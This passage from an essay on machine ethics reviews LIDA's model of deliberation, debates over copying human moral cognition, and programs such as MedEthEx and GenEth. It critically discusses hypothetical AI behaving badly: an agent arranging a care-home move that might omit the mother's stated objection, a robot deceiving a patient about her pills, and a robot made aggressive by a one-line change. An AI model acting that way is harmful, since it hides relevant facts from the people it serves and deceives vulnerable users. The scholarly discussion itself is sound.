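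The evidence for this account is indirect. Arvan cites research suggesting that psychopaths and adolescents are less able or less inclined to imagine their futures. In other experiments, prompting people to think about the future reduced their willingness to lie and cheat, while magnetic stimulation that inhibited mental time-travel made their moral decisions worse. These findings link imagining the future with restraint, but they do not show that people settle the meaning of "harm" by negotiation. A person can refrain from stealing without being good at interpreting principles.

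The account also risks circularity, because a machine would have to interpret "coercion" and "fair" before it could apply the four principles. Arvan answers that it would interpret them as people do when they interpret them properly. But people who disagree about abortion all think they are interpreting "harm" properly. Nor can the machine rely on the moral community to decide what counts as coercion, since it needs the principle about coercion to identify that community. The account rightly excludes outright racists from the community, but it does so by applying that principle, not through negotiation.

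Criticism can also come too late to prevent harm, as when the public reacts to a self-driving car's crash after its passengers have died. The car would have to predict that reaction and care about it in advance, and Arvan accepts that programmers would have to supply both the foresight and the motivation. Other researchers have since proposed giving powerful systems human-like social motives.

### How LIDA selects an action

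The design in the 2010 paper uses LIDA, a model of human cognition that Franklin's research group was developing. LIDA extends an earlier program, IDA, which found new postings for American sailors at the end of a tour of duty.

LIDA is a computational model of *global workspace theory*, which the neuropsychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. The theory describes the nervous system as many specialised processes running in parallel. Coalitions of these processes compete for attention, and the winner occupies a "global workspace", which broadcasts its contents to all the other processes so that any of them can contribute to a response. According to the theory, a person is conscious of the broadcast contents, at least in the sense that they function as conscious information. Wallach and colleagues leave open whether a moral agent would also need to have experiences.

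A LIDA agent runs through a continual series of short *cognitive cycles*. In a care robot built on this model, one cycle might go like this:

1. Detectors pick out simple features from the robot's cameras and microphones. Perceptual memory combines them into things it recognises, such as a woman, a chair and a lack of movement.
2. These perceptions bring back associated memories, such as a fall last month. Codelets, which are small programs with one task each, assemble the perceptions, the memories and whatever remains from recent cycles into a model of the current situation.
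3. The model contains too much to consider at once. Attention codelets look for particular kinds of information and gather what they find into coalitions. The coalition about the woman's stillness beats the one about the robot's low battery.
4. The robot broadcasts the winning information to all its components. The most important recipient is procedural memory, which stores templates for actions. Each template contains an action, a context and a likely result, with a number that estimates how likely the result is.
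5. Templates that fit the broadcast become candidates. The robot selects one, such as speaking to the woman, and carries it out.

The model assumes that a cycle takes a person roughly 300 milliseconds. Cycles overlap, so a person can complete five to ten a second. Many of the selected actions are internal, such as adding a detail to the model of the situation. Wallach and colleagues cite neuroscientific evidence consistent with such cycles but say none of it is conclusive.

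Feelings supply all of a LIDA agent's motivation. Each feeling is a node in perceptual memory, always positive or always negative, with a strength that changes from moment to moment. The distress of holding one's breath too long is one node and the relief of breathing again is another. A feeling helps its coalition win attention, and then makes the agent more likely to select certain actions. It can also affect how the agent performs the action, as when an angry person grips a drink too hard. Learning increases with the strength of the feeling up to a point and then declines.

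The agent's values consist of associations between feelings and particular people, objects or situations. An association fades quickly unless it receives attention, and grows stronger each time it does. These values may be bad. The paper gives the example of negative feelings that become associated with anyone outside the agent's own group and turn into prejudice.

Moral rules are stored information, like facts about the world. A rule such as "thou shalt not steal" has no built-in authority over the agent's actions. It can influence a deliberation only if it comes to mind and gets the agent's attention over competing thoughts.

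### Deliberating about stolen software

Wallach and colleagues think that people make almost all their decisions, including moral ones, within a single cycle. Deliberation usually begins when a situation seems new and no learned response fits it. LIDA's account of deliberation comes from the psychologist William James, who in 1890 described a voluntary decision as a contest between ideas that propose an action, object to it or support it. In LIDA, attention codelets play these roles.

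The paper's main example is about an employee whose company has a licence for Photoshop, an expensive image-editing program. She has become comfortable with it at work and feels an urge to copy it on to her home computer.

A proposer codelet wins the competition for attention, so the idea of copying Photoshop comes to mind. The broadcast activates a template for deliberation. Its first step writes the proposal into the workspace and creates a timekeeper to start a timer. If the timer runs out before an objection arises, the proposal will probably become the next action.

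The employee already associates copying with stealing, so the proposal brings the rule against stealing out of memory. An objector codelet forms a coalition around the thought that copying Photoshop would be stealing. When this coalition wins attention in a later cycle, the rule enters the decision by stopping and resetting the timer.

A supporter codelet then brings up the thought that she would use the program for work that benefits the company, and the timer restarts. The next objection is that she would also use it for personal projects, and the reply is that most of the work would be for the company.

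This doesn't go on forever because each codelet weakens every time it gets attention, and the timekeeper allows slightly less time after each restart. A deadline shortens the time further. The employee acts when a proposal has gone unopposed for long enough.

The paper does not say whether she copies the software. A strong urge to copy it would outlast a weak objection. But if her rule against stealing is strongly connected to shame or fear, the rule would outlast the urge, and she would have to think of something better, such as asking the company for a second licence.

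She also learns from deliberating. If she often rejects copying for the same reason, she may form a narrower rule against copying software without a licence, which will become linked to negative feelings. Eventually the rule may stop the proposal from coming to mind. Some licences allow a second copy at home, and someone who has thought this through at least once can also learn to make that copy without deliberating again. After acting, she compares the result with what she expected, and any difference makes her more or less likely to do the same again.

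A LIDA agent can also plan by building imaginary situations in its workspace. The paper describes an architect who has to fit a house on a wooded site while saving as many trees as possible. She can imagine different arrangements of rooms and judge them on practical, aesthetic and moral grounds before anyone cuts down a tree.

LIDA therefore shows one way to combine quick dispositions with reflection on principles, and how each could change the other. It is also a believable model of a person being tempted. This realism has drawbacks as well as benefits in a machine, because a designer who wanted a computer to respect software licences would not normally give it a desire to copy Photoshop illegally.

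The greater difficulty is that strength and timing decide the outcome. A sound objection may lose because it is weakly linked to feeling or because the deadline is close. Wallach and colleagues anticipate the complaint that this is a battle of urges, and reply that it counts as deliberation when the competing elements correspond to reasons. But the better reason may not be the stronger one. The agent's earlier experience determines which is stronger, so a LIDA agent would be only as reliable as that experience. Wallach and colleagues largely accept this. They compare the agent to a young adult who needs much experience to become morally sensitive, and warn that it could act on strong impulses without considering other people's needs.

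### What Franklin's group had built

The Photoshop example describes how LIDA would make a moral decision, but the 2010 paper reports no test in which a program made one. IDA and parts of LIDA worked, but other parts of LIDA existed only as designs. Nobody had yet designed the attention codelets that would look for morally relevant information, or implemented the process that would monitor a deliberation and end it if it went on too long. Franklin's group had postponed work on language until the rest of the model was running.

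LIDA had no theory of mind, although Wallach and colleagues thought it would need something like one in social settings. They had ideas for addressing this and other challenges, but described them as initially "only theories with no proof of concept". The following year, *Consciousness and Ethics* reported no moral test and said that neither LIDA nor any other system of its kind was fully implemented.

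The design therefore provides no evidence that copying human architecture makes a machine behave well. A useful test would give a LIDA agent and a simpler program the same unfamiliar cases, including some in which acting well required a sacrifice. It would then repeat the cases after removing LIDA's feelings or its capacity to deliberate. If the simpler program did just as well, the human-like parts would be unnecessary for those cases.

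### If human mechanisms are optional

Wallach and colleagues call human cognition the only available model, but they concede that a machine does not have to emulate its mechanisms to reach a comparable level of general intelligence. They also ask whether LIDA's mechanisms might meet the practical demands of moral decision-making even if people's minds work differently.

The argument from the only working example is therefore useful as advice about where to begin, since a designer who had read only ethical theory might overlook much of what a moral agent needs. But a designer who knows what a machine must do still has to decide how it should do it.

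Human moral reasoning works as part of a whole person, who has a body, a childhood and neighbours who object to bad behaviour. LIDA reproduces some parts of such a person, following one theory of the mind that its designers admit may prove inadequate. Even if every part worked as they hoped, the combination might lack whatever makes people tolerably reliable.

The concession weakens Arvan's argument less directly. He needs to show that other methods cannot produce interpretations that are flexible without being dangerous. Language models already interpret words like "harm" flexibly, although nobody programmed them to carry out the negotiation he describes. If they also prove safe in unfamiliar cases, mental time-travel will be one of several solutions.

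The concession weakens the argument about understanding and correction least, because that argument does not depend on human mechanisms being the best available. A robot might predict the effects of its actions better than any person and still need to know what its owner means when she calls one of those actions cruel. But a robot could learn that without an urge to steal, a global workspace or a new cognitive cycle several times a second.

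## The case against copying human moral cognition

Some researchers reject human moral cognition as a model because they want machines to be morally better than people. Others want machines to be safe tools and people to make the moral decisions. In *The Human Side of Artificial Intelligence*, Butkus (2020) finds human and artificial cognition so different that it is unclear why one should emulate the other.

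### Machines that are better than people

Gips observed that few people live as moral saints, and added, "But a robot could." The philosopher Eric Dietrich, whom van Wynsberghe and Robbins also quote, went further in 2001. He thought that evolution had made people immoral, and proposed that humans "exit the stage" and leave the planet to machines that would be a vast improvement. His proposal does not follow from his complaint. If machines would treat people better than people do, that is a reason to build them, but people could benefit only if they still existed.

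Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson take a milder view in the joint paper by Poulsen and colleagues. They agree with Dietrich that people evolved to favour themselves and their own group, but note that a machine need not share this bias. They would draw a principle from cases on which ethicists agree and have it govern everything a robot does. The robot would have no emotions, because emotions carry people away, but it would have to recognise the feelings of the people around it. The Andersons hope that such robots would serve as role models. They also want robots to do more than avoid harm. In their example, a robot minding a small child might rightly push him over to stop him running in front of a car.

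Alejandro Rosas thinks natural selection made people both selfish and moral, and he would build only impartial morality into a machine. The machine would then have what Kant called a "holy will", which follows the moral law spontaneously because it has no contrary desires. Rosas would still guide its moral learning, as parents guide a child's.

Both proposals keep part of human morality. The Andersons would imitate selected people's answers on selected cases, and Rosas would keep one half of what he takes to be human nature. They reject copying the whole person, including the urge to steal software, which LIDA would reproduce.

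Impartiality may be too simple a standard for a carer. A strictly impartial robot might abandon its patient to help a needier stranger next door, but most people think a carer has special duties to the person in her care. Rosas could reply that an impartial rule can assign each robot its own patient. But the designer must then make a moral judgement to distinguish this acceptable favouritism from nepotism.

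Built-in morality can also be fragile. Alan Winfield reports in the joint paper that he and a colleague made an ethical robot aggressive by changing less than one line of code. The robot's ethical rules were only a few lines long, which made them easy to inspect but also easy to corrupt.

### Better by what standard?

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins object that machines could be morally better than people only if there were a standard of moral truth to judge them by. They think anyone who claims that machines could be better must assume that some moral truths hold whatever anyone believes or wants, and that we can know what they are. If a machine produced a moral truth that nobody had recognised before, people would have to take its superiority on faith. The result of a chess game shows who played better, but if a car drove off a cliff, killing its one passenger to save five people in another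 car, people would continue to disagree about whether it had done the right thing.

Formosa and Ryan reply that the comparison doesn't require such truths. Unlike a driver acting on instinct, a car might have time to weigh moral considerations, and they think it is better to do so before a life-and-death decision. This shows at most that the car would follow a better procedure, since a car that weighed the considerations badly could still do worse than a frightened driver who just braked.

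Rosas says instead that we already agree on a minimum that machines should share, since few of us would dismiss human rights and democratic law as fictions, and that we can look for compromises when rights conflict. In the same joint paper, Erica Neely adds that nobody expects people to wait for a final ethical theory before they act.

These replies support only a limited claim. Nearly everyone agrees that a carer should not steal from a patient or neglect one because of her race. A robot that never did either would be better than many carers by the carers' own standard, whether or not moral truths exist independently of human attitudes. But it might not be better at deciding whether a confused patient may refuse a bath. The Andersons accept a similar limit, since they would not let machines act autonomously where ethicists disagree.

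Consistency, which supporters often list as an advantage of machines, is valuable only if the machine is consistently right. A tired nurse may misjudge one patient and do better with the next, but if a manufacturer installs a mistaken principle in ten thousand robots, they will all misjudge the same kind of patient every time.

### Does good judgement need emotion?

Some philosophers cited by van Wynsberghe and Robbins hold that emotion is a necessary part of moral judgement. On one version of this view, emotion is a way of perceiving. A nurse may feel uneasy when a patient says "I'm fine", because the nurse has registered the patient's flat voice and untouched lunch before she can say what is wrong. Without the unease, the nurse might not have noticed a problem.

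Butkus adds that an agent without compassion can reason coherently to a repugnant conclusion. If it cares only about the total good, it may favour experiments on unwilling people whenever the majority benefits. If it follows a strict duty of honesty, it may tell everyone the blunt truth whatever the effect.

Formosa and Ryan answer that emotions may be essential to good human decisions without being essential to good decisions in general. They point to work on programming functional equivalents of emotions such as guilt, which would influence a machine's choices without the machine feeling anything. Neely notes that utilitarianism, Kant's ethics and virtue ethics do not specifically require an agent who can feel. But a machine that can state one of these theories may still be unable to apply it to a patient who is hiding her distress.

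Butkus's examples do not clearly depend on emotion either. A machine with no feelings could reject the experiments because the subjects had not consented. The argument about perception is stronger, and researchers could test it by comparing what a robot and a group of good nurses notice about the same patients. The argument alone does not show that a well-trained robot would overlook the untouched lunch.

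Supporters of emotionless machines disagree about whether a robot should display feelings. The Andersons think it wrong to make vulnerable people believe that a robot has feelings for them. Rosas considers the display acceptable, and not deceptive, as long as the robot really follows the principles that the display suggests. He contrasts such a robot with a person who fakes friendliness to hide an intention to do harm.

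### Safe tools

A machine that makes no moral decisions does not need human moral cognition. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that machines can work in morally charged situations without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home needs training, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. The AI system Corti analyzes emergency calls for patterns in breathing and speech that suggest a heart attack, but the human operator decides what to do.

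Van Wynsberghe and Robbins recommend dealing with dangerous machines in the usual ways, such as putting guards on lawnmowers and sensors in lift doors, and not using chainsaws in daycare centres. Calling a robot "moral" may also mislead its user into believing that it cares about her. They therefore propose a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, while academics continue to study the issues.

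The computer scientist Joanna Bryson supports the tools position for another reason. She argues that societies construct both their artefacts and their ethical systems, so they have to decide what place AI should have rather than discover it. She concludes that we are obliged not to build AI to which we would have obligations. This is a particular problem for imitating the architecture of human moral cognition, since we might have obligations to a machine with something like human needs.

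Fabio Fossa shows why safety may not be enough. He imagines a very ill patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating, and a robot that continues to feed her without physically hurting her. The robot is safe, but many people would say it wrongs her. Formosa and Ryan add that a safe robot, though it will not push anyone into a river, may not pull a drowning person out. They also describe a robot triage nurse that may not have enough medicine for all its patients. They think some machines should make moral decisions in such cases, when asking a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise inappropriate.

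One of van Wynsberghe and Robbins's own examples also counts against relying on safe tools. A woman who has had a few drinks tries to escape a violent partner, but her car detects the alcohol and will not start. They use the case to show how hard it is to say what counts as misusing a machine. But the car is a safe tool working as its designers intended. Formosa and Ryan ask whether it is better than a machine that could consider her situation. The car might be better if drunk drivers could easily persuade the more flexible machine to let them drive.

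Sison and Redín (2021) reply to such cases in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*. They argue that safe machines are insufficient only if people choose to put machines in these situations and remove themselves from the decision. This is true, and a hospital could require a nurse to approve every meal the robot serves, but the robot would then save the nurse much less work.

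Fossa still regards such machines as tools, but he wants them to be morally sensitive. If somebody automated the whole emergency line, he would want the system to work in a way its human operators would find morally satisfactory. So even a tool may have to imitate some people's answers.

### Limiting where machines work

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins take AlphaGo, Google's program for playing Go, as a model for managing unpredictable machines. Its next move may be impossible to foresee, but it can affect only the game. Robbins later developed this idea under the name "envelopment". A dishwasher, for example, works inside a box, so it cannot hit anyone, whereas a humanoid robot washing dishes might. On his account, we have enveloped an AI system when we know its training data, inputs, functions, outputs and boundaries.

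To envelop self-driving cars, a city would need zones with special signs and no pedestrians, cyclists or human drivers. Formosa and Ryan object that this could make people less safe overall, by leaving them exposed to human drivers everywhere else. A car could also break down in front of another inside the zone.

Neely objects in the joint paper that a general-purpose system will encounter moral situations in the course of its work, as people do. She was writing about future machines, but by 2026 people were using a single assistant to plan meals, ask about a parent's medicines and write to an estranged brother. Some also connected it to their email and files and used it as an agent, which carries out a task with many steps without a person directing each one.

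Such an assistant fails most of Robbins's conditions. Its training data contain more text than anyone could read. Its inputs include whatever the user types and whatever it finds in messages or on web pages. It has no single function, and its output could be a recipe or a payment. People do have considerable control over its boundaries. They can deny it access to a bank account, let it write messages but not send them, or require approval before it deletes anything.

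These limits reduce the damage an agent can do, but moral choices still arise within them. Suppose a man asks an agent to arrange his mother's move to a care home, and gives it access only to her letters and his calendar. It finds a letter in which she says she does not want to go. The agent can tell him, carry on without mentioning the letter, or stop. Its choice matters to her even though nobody gave it a moral role. If it writes to the care home without mentioning her wishes, requiring the son's approval of the message will not protect her.

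A strict defender of safe tools could consistently conclude that nobody should use a general-purpose agent for this task. But that would rule out much of what makes these systems useful, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins hoped to keep the benefits of AI in morally charged settings. Their moratorium would not prevent this use anyway, because it covers only robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, and a company could sell the same agent without claiming that it has them.

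### Can a machine be a moral agent?

Even a very good copy of human moral cognition might not be a moral agent. Sison and Redín rely on Aristotle's view that a voluntary action originates in an agent who knows what she is doing. They argue that a machine's goals always come from outside and that the machine only works out how to achieve them.

Sison and Redín also use Aristotle's distinction between production and action. We judge production by technique, but a voluntary action also reflects on the person's character. A robot that gets a reluctant patient to eat has done its job well, as a good oven does, while a nurse who patiently does the same has also acted well as a person. Sison and Redín add that an agent that cannot behave badly is probably not free, so the holy will Rosas describes would count against his machine being a moral agent.

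Sison and Redín's claim that machines only follow algorithms is less convincing for systems that learn. Developers do not write a language model's responses in advance, and people are also shaped by genes and an upbringing they did not choose. Sison and Redín can answer that human desires belong to a living being that can flourish, while a machine has no such good of its own. Their argument then depends much less on algorithms than on the difference between living things and machines.

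Other critics, including Torrance and Himma, hold that moral agency requires sentience or consciousness. Gudmunsen (2023) disagrees in *Artificial Moral Agency*, arguing that consciousness cannot be a condition of moral agency because people can competently judge whether a non-human is a moral agent without knowing whether it is conscious. In his view, a moral agent must respond adequately to moral reasons and be responsible for what it does, which requires autonomy.

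Gudmunsen thinks no existing artificial system meets both conditions. Many systems that could respond to moral reasons would do so by deferring to other people's moral views. Someone who always asks her priest what to do and obeys may behave very well, but she relies on his understanding of why it is right. A machine that imitates people's answers relies on their understanding in much the same way.

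These objections mainly concern who is to blame when something goes wrong. Sison and Redín hold people responsible for what machines do, and so do the Andersons, who want machines to behave ethically without being full moral agents. A designer still has to decide when the robot should check on the woman in the chair. A robot that defers to people might handle this well if the case resembles ones people have judged. In an unfamiliar case, it would have no judgment to copy and would need some understanding of the reasons behind earlier judgments.

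### Losing moral skill

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins say that even if a machine made better moral decisions than people, that might not be a good reason to use it. Aristotle thought a good life required gaining moral understanding through practice. The philosopher Shannon Vallor has warned of *moral deskilling*, in which people who leave moral decisions to machines lose the ability to make them. For example, a daughter whose mother's robot always decides when to intervene gets little practice at telling whether her mother wants to be alone or is feeling low, so she may judge badly if the robot breaks down.

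One worry is that people who rely on AI for moral decisions will lose their own moral skills. Adam Poulsen compares this to Socrates' fear that writing would make people forgetful, which he says nobody has shown to be true. He expects people to keep their moral skills because they will continue to deal with one another. Neely points out that she does not leave all her arithmetic to a calculator. People who own calculators probably do get less practice at long division, but this matters little because calculators are reliable and everyone agrees on the answers. We cannot assume that AI will be as reliable on moral questions, or that people will agree on the answers.

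Formosa and Ryan take the worry more seriously. They think it depends on which decisions people hand over to machines and how often, and they advise particular caution in care work. People could still exercise moral skill in their relationships, through literature and video games, or by using machines as advisers. But they think it would be perverse to refuse to build better decision-makers just so that people could go on making worse decisions, which can harm patients.

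If robots become role models, as the Andersons hope, people's moral skill could improve. Sison and Redín ask why, if these machines are so beneficial, anyone would limit them to some people or domains, and who would decide. None of these contributors offers evidence from people who have lived with such a machine, so we do not know how much skill people would lose or gain. The worry about losing moral skill applies to any machine that makes people's moral decisions for them, including a perfect copy of a wise nurse. It is a reason to prefer a robot that tells the daughter what it has noticed and leaves the decision to her when there is time.

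### Butkus on copying a different kind of mind

Butkus charitably describes human moral reasoning as "haphazard". Emotions, unconscious associations and the framing of a problem all affect what people decide. Much of the cognition behind this reasoning developed through social life, which made people sensitive to emotional cues and able to imagine another person's perspective. It also left them vulnerable to shaming, peer pressure and groupthink, and inclined to favour their own group.

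A designer who copied this architecture could reproduce its faults along with its strengths. A robot that cared about other people's disapproval might be gentle with its patient, but it might also go along with ward staff who had stopped listening to complaints. But leaving out the social and non-rational parts, Butkus says, would produce an "Other" whose moral experience is alien to us and whose conclusions may differ radically from ours.

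Programmers who write moral rules for a machine build in their own cultural biases. Letting the machine learn its own rules does not avoid the problem, because people can manipulate it into repeating their worst opinions. Even without malice or prejudice, a machine can draw an inappropriate conclusion from accurate data. Butkus gives the example of a system that recommends *The Human Centipede*, a gruesome horror film, to somebody who has watched *A Bug's Life*, a cartoon about insects working together.

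He also questions why anyone would want to replace human contact in care. Even if engineers could simulate compassion, patients might not bond with the robot or trust it. He expects people to trust machines more for analysing information. But he cites survey data from Japan and elsewhere in which people were much more willing to accept care from robots, and said they would not feel the pressure to bond that they would feel with a human carer. Some patients may prefer help that does not require them to be sociable.

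Butkus claims only that it is unclear why machines should resemble people. The differences he describes show that copying human moral cognition will be difficult and incomplete, but not that it is undesirable. A designer could also copy selectively, as Rosas proposes. Sensitivity to others and favouritism towards one's own group may have developed together in people, but a machine might be able to have the sensitivity without the favouritism. Language models complicate the choice because they are built quite unlike a brain but learn from human writing, so they might acquire human prejudices and also make mistakes that no person would.

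Gudmunsen wants artificial moral agents to have their own values, because a non-human viewpoint could expose errors that all humans share. Consulting more humans about those errors, he writes, is like trying to "dry yourself with a wet towel". A machine that copied us more closely would help less, so he would let artificial agents evolve. But people would still have to tell the machine's insights from its mistakes, and Gudmunsen says he is not trying to solve practical problems. For example, a care robot should not act on an original moral idea before anyone has examined it.

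The care robot from earlier, whose user has not moved from her chair for some time, would look different under each position.

| Position | How the designer would build the robot | What it would do about the woman in the chair |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate human moral cognition | Give it human moral concepts, and perhaps attention and motives modelled on a person's | Notice her stillness, weigh her privacy against the danger, and explain its choice in terms she and her daughter use |
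| Make it better than people | Take principles from cases on which ethicists agree, and leave out self-interest | Apply the same principle every time, and call a person where ethicists disagree |
| Keep it a safe tool | Limit its tasks and leave moral decisions to people; Fossa would let it act within moral constraints that people set | Alert a nurse, who decides; on Fossa's version, check on her itself within those constraints |
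| Do not assume that it should think like a person (Butkus) | Use it mainly to analyse information, and make clear that it does not reason as people do | Report what its sensors detect to a human carer, who visits her |

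## What has programming ethical theories shown?

Gips expected that programming an ethical theory would help people understand it, but experts have not always been able to tell which theory a program applies. Tolmeijer and colleagues surveyed 48 machines that applied some kind of ethics. Two philosophers and a computer scientist sorted the papers describing these machines by ethical theory. After several rounds of discussion, they still disagreed about four papers and labelled them "ambiguous".

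### Jeremy, a utilitarian program

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes an early program called Jeremy. It applies Jeremy Bentham's form of utilitarianism, in which the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure, with everyone counted equally. The user lists the people an action would affect and estimates how much pleasure or displeasure each would feel and how likely that is. Jeremy scores the pleasure or displeasure from −2 to 2 and the likelihood as 0.8, 0.5 or 0.2, multiplies the two numbers for each person, and adds up the results.

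Suppose a man is deciding whether to visit his mother on Sunday. She is very likely to find the visit very pleasant, which scores 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. He is moderately likely to find it somewhat unpleasant, which scores −1 × 0.5 = −0.5. The visit's total score is 1.1, and Jeremy recommends it unless another action scores higher.

These numbers fill some of the gaps that Gips had listed, but the programmers picked them, and another programmer could have made a very pleasurable afternoon worth three times as much as a somewhat pleasurable one. Anderson and colleagues then gave up on the theory because it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. Philosophers had made that objection long before anyone wrote Jeremy, so they learned little about utilitarianism from writing it. They did keep scoring how strongly an action satisfies or violates a duty.

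### Scoring a patient's refusal

Anderson and colleagues agreed with the philosopher W. D. Ross that no single principle is enough. Ross listed seven prima facie duties, including keeping promises, returning favours and avoiding harm, but told people to use their intuition when the duties conflict. Anderson and colleagues thought this would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing, because anyone could claim that the most convenient duty was the weightiest. They wrote MedEthEx, a program meant to learn from examples how to decide between conflicting duties.

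MedEthEx deals with one medical dilemma. A competent adult has refused a treatment, and a health worker must either try again to change his mind or accept his decision. The relevant duties are preventing harm, improving the patient's quality of life, and respecting his autonomy. An action that will probably prevent severe harm scores +2 for the first duty, and one that will probably allow it scores −2. The scale for quality of life works the same way. For autonomy, trying again always scores −1. Accepting scores +2 if the worker thinks the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if she does not.

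In one of the paper's cases, a patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs. The antibiotic would almost certainly cure his infection, which will otherwise probably kill him.

| Duty | Try again | Accept | Accept minus try again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent harm | +2 | −2 | −4 |
| Improve quality of life | +2 | −2 | −4 |
| Respect autonomy | −1 | +2 | +3 |

According to the project's ethicist, the doctor should accept the patient's refusal. The team trained MedEthEx on this case and three others. In one, a patient who has heard false rumours refuses a drug that would only relieve some symptoms of a passing virus, and the doctor should accept. In another, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself that he does not have cancer, and the doctor should try again to persuade him. In the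 third, a depressed patient refuses simple surgery to remove a large growth from his face, and the doctor should also try again.

The program used *inductive logic programming*, a technique that searches for logical rules covering all the correct examples and none of the incorrect ones. The team made the incorrect examples by swapping the two actions in each case. MedEthEx learned four rules, and prefers one action to the other if any of them holds:

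1. The action is ahead by at least 3 on autonomy.
2. It is behind by no more than 1 on harm, 3 on quality of life and 1 on autonomy.
3. It is ahead by at least 1 on harm and behind by no more than 2 on autonomy.
4. It is ahead by at least 3 on quality of life and behind by no more than 2 on autonomy.

For the religious patient, accepting is ahead by 3 on autonomy, so it meets the first rule. Trying again is far ahead on the other two duties, but it is behind by 3 on autonomy, which is more than any of the rules allows.

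If the same patient refuses the antibiotic because of a false rumour, accepting his refusal scores +1 for autonomy instead of +2, and no other score changes. Trying again to persuade him is now behind by only 2, so it meets the third and fourth rules, while accepting meets none. The program therefore recommends trying again.

Changing one score by a single point reversed the answer, and a person has to assign that score. To count a refusal as fully autonomous, the worker must decide that the patient understands his situation, that nobody is pressuring him, and that pain, irrational fear or passing values are not driving his choice. The system's interface presents questions to help with the scoring. Still, two doctors who disagreed about this patient would probably disagree about whether his refusal was autonomous, and the system applies its learned rules only after someone has decided that.

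### Was the principle new?

The principle is that a health worker should challenge a patient's refusal if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow any harm or severely reduce the patient's quality of life. This is apparently the principle the Andersons say nobody had stated before.

The scales allow 18 cases. In nine of them the refusal is fully autonomous, and the program always accepts it. The program did not discover this half of the principle, because Anderson and colleagues state it themselves when explaining why the religious patient's refusal should stand.

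Of the other nine cases, the program advises the doctor to try again in seven and accept the refusal in two. Anderson and colleagues think the result supports Ross's view that the duty to avoid harm outweighs the duty to do good, since any harm justifies a challenge, but a loss of benefit must be severe to do so. But the four training cases also fit a rule that treats the two duties as equals. Under this rule, the doctor adds the scores for harm and quality of life that trying again receives, and challenges any refusal that is not fully autonomous if the total is at least 2. The virus case scores 0 + 1, so she accepts. The cancer case scores 1 + 1 and the facial growth case 0 + 2, so she tries again in both.

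The equal rule and the learned one give different answers in only one of the 18 cases, where accepting would allow some harm but would not affect the patient's quality of life. No training case covers it. MedEthEx's answer is to try again, because its algorithm selects rules with few conditions and makes each one as general as it can without covering a known wrong answer. The paper counts all the untrained cases as correctly covered, so its ethicist presumably accepted this answer. If so, the support for Ross comes from that one judgement, which someone could have asked for without writing a program, although the scoring made it easy to find the case worth asking about.

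Anderson and colleagues also say that giving each duty a weight cannot reproduce the ethicists' answers, and two of the cases are enough to check this. Let the weights be *h* for harm, *q* for quality of life and *a* for autonomy. In the cancer case, trying again is ahead by 2 on both harm and quality of life and behind by 2 on autonomy, so it wins only if *h* + *q* is greater than *a*. In the religious case, accepting wins only if 3*a* is greater than 4*h* + 4*q*, which requires *a* to be greater than *h* + *q*, so no positive weights can satisfy both conditions.

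On these scales, full autonomy works more like a veto than a weight. But if a fully autonomous refusal scored 10 instead of 2, weights of 2, 1 and 1.5 would give the program's answer in all 18 cases.

MedEthEx shows that a theory with several duties can have a definite procedure for resolving conflicts between them, at least for one narrow dilemma. Anderson and colleagues claim little more than that. We learned nothing from the program about how doctors decide, because nobody compared its steps with theirs.

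### GenEth and the agreement of ethicists

The Andersons' later program, GenEth, uses the same kind of learning in other domains. It builds a principle through a dialogue with ethicists, who supply cases and correct its answers. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2018) expect ethicists to agree in many of the areas where people are likely to use autonomous machines. They tested the principles with an "Ethical Turing Test", which measures how often ethicists give the same answers as the program. The ethicists agreed with the program in 123 of 140 judgements, the 88 per cent that did not reassure Arvan.

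Ethicists supply the cases from which GenEth learns and then judge the result, so a high score means that GenEth has extended their views successfully. Even perfect agreement with them would not show that its principles were right, because the ethicists might all share a mistake.

Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, make a stronger version of this objection. They cite research suggesting that professional ethicists' intuitions are as vulnerable to bias and irrelevant details as other people's. A system trained on those intuitions cannot supply the principles for deciding which to trust. They propose starting from principles that philosophers have defended independently, and writing them in a formal logic. For any rule a machine might follow, the principles yield a factual statement that must be true if the rule is ethical. Machine learning is then used only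 to determine whether that statement is true.

For example, a care robot might follow the rule "if she refuses her pills, tell her they are sweets". Under the principle of universalization, we judge an act by what would happen if everyone who wanted to do it felt free to. The plan fails if patients would stop believing care robots once all of them did this, and whether they would is a factual question.

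This design separates the moral premises from the facts more clearly than MedEthEx does. But the Andersons can reply that philosophers also defend a principle partly by showing that it gives the right answers in particular cases. Someone who distrusts all judgements about cases will have trouble defending a principle about lying to patients.

The Andersons later used GenEth to develop a principle for a small humanoid robot that helps old people. Kim and colleagues credit Bringsjord's group with the first attempts to write philosophers' principles in deontic logic, the logic of obligation. *METHAD*, by Meier, Hein and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich, describes an algorithm for moral dilemmas in hospitals. Like MedEthEx, it was meant to advise doctors and leave the decision to them. IEAI's *METHAD*, a page from the university's institute for AI ethics, lists the project as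 finished.

### Guarini's neural network

The philosopher Marcello Guarini used a program to study whether moral judgement needs principles. Jonathan Dancy, who told Allen that a moral machine need not follow principles, is a *particularist*. Particularists think that the features of each case, not principles, determine whether an act is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* illustrates this with killing in self-defence. A defender of principles can say that the true principle is "killing is wrong except in self-defence". A particularist can accept every verdict this principle gives and still deny that the principle makes them correct.

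Dancy suggested that neural networks might show how a person could sort moral cases without principles. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and it learns by adjusting the strength of the connections. Guarini trained small networks on descriptions of one person killing another or letting another die, with details such as a motive or a consequence. He labelled each case acceptable or unacceptable but gave the networks no rule. After training, they could classify new cases.

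In *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), Guarini uses the networks to cast doubt on Dancy's suggestion, although they seem to support it. His argument relies on the idea of a *surveyable* standard, one short and simple enough for a person to take in. A trained network applies the same enormous formula to every case, so in a sense it follows a rule, though nobody could learn that rule or teach it. The interesting question is whether shorter standards also describe what the network does.

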